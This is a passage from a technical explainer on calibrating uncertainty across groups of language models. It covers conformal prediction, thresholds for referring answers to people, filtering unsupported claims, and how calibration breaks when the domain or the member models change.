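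| Rule | Unanimous wrong answers referred | Unanimous right answers referred |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with several answers | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest pooled probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest pooled probability, tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy, tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Conformal prediction would cut the error rate among unanimous answers from 14.6% to about 4.3%. The simple threshold of 0.95 would cut it to about 4.6% and let the software answer about 190 more questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that conformal prediction is not clearly better at catching errors. Its advantages are its stated coverage and the short list of plausible answers it gives the person who takes over.

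The averages also hide failures in individual subjects. In law, the method referred 97.5% of unanimous wrong answers but also 95.9% of unanimous right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In mathematics, it referred only 11.4% of unanimous wrong answers. The coverage guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it does not hold if the software stops at the first round that gives a single answer.

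Long texts need a different target, so the method in *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) limits the chance that a text keeps even one unsupported claim. It combines several models' texts into one, splits it into claims, and scores each claim by how little support it has in the original texts. For every calibration text, it records the lowest score of any unsupported claim. With 99 calibration texts and a 10% target, the cutoff is the tenth smallest of these scores, and the method keeps only claims that score below it.

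On biographies, the method met all six error targets on average, but it kept only 1.7% to 9.8% of the supported claims and left 30% to 75% of the texts empty. An empty text counts as a success because it contains no false claims. At the 10% target, agreement between models kept 3.1% of supported claims, while the best score from a single model kept 0.9%. On medical questions, agreement kept 37.3% of supported claims, but 89.8% of answers were fully supported, just under the 90% target. When several models repeat a false claim, its uncertainty score is as low as a true claim's, so a cutoff strict enough to remove it also removes many true claims.

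Another approach builds a conformal set for each model and then merges the sets. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) cites work showing that combining the models' scores before building a set preserves more information. Merging sets can also weaken the guarantee. For example, keeping only the answers that appear in all three models' 90% sets lowers the guaranteed coverage to 70%, because each set may miss the right answer on a different 10% of questions.

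### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold or cutoff applies only to the kind of questions and the group of models it was calibrated on. For a 10% error target, Wang and colleagues' final-round cutoffs were 0.126 in mathematics and 0.984 in law, so an answer needed a pooled probability of at least 0.874 to enter the set in mathematics but only 0.016 in law. If the mathematics cutoff were used for law, the sets would miss the right answer far more often than the 10% target. Rahali and colleagues warn that a threshold calibrated on biographies carries no guarantee for medical questions.

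A group's calibration can fail even when the task seems unchanged. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* points out that calibration on a whole set of questions need not hold on part of it. Suppose a group gives all its answers 80% confidence and is right on 90% of historical questions and 70% of legal ones. It is calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but its confidence is too high for a user who asks only about law.

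Changing the members has a similar effect. Removing model 3 from the running example lowers the group entropy from 1.32 to 1.03 bits. At a threshold of 1.2 bits, the software would decline the question with three members but answer it with two. A new model version, prompt, sampling temperature or method of grouping answers can also shift the scores, so each of these changes requires a new calibration.

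### Choosing an action

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes that an ambiguous question and one that the model cannot answer call for different responses, even if their total uncertainty is the same. Splitting the total uncertainty into within-model and between-model parts helps to narrow down the cause.

The cutoffs for high and low values should come from held-out questions, and they also depend on the number of candidate answers. On a yes/no question, the within-model part and the disagreement part add up to at most 1 bit, so they can't both be near their maximum at once. If the within-model part is 0.9 bits, for example, disagreement is at most 0.1 bits.

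| Within models | Between models | Likely situation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The members agree confidently. They may be right or share an error. | Answer if the stakes are low. **Agreement does not certify the answer**, so check important ones against an outside source and regularly audit a sample of the rest. |
| Low | High | Confident members conflict, or they differ in format or in how they read the question. | Rule out differences in format and meaning, then look up the disputed fact or give a person the competing answers. |
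| High | Low | The members share the same doubt. The question may be ambiguous, have several right answers or lie beyond what they know. | Ask the user to clarify. If the question is already clear, retrieve evidence or decline. |
| High | High | The members are unsure and favour different answers, or too few samples have exaggerated their disagreement. | Draw more samples if there were few. If both parts stay high, retrieve evidence or refer the question to a person. |
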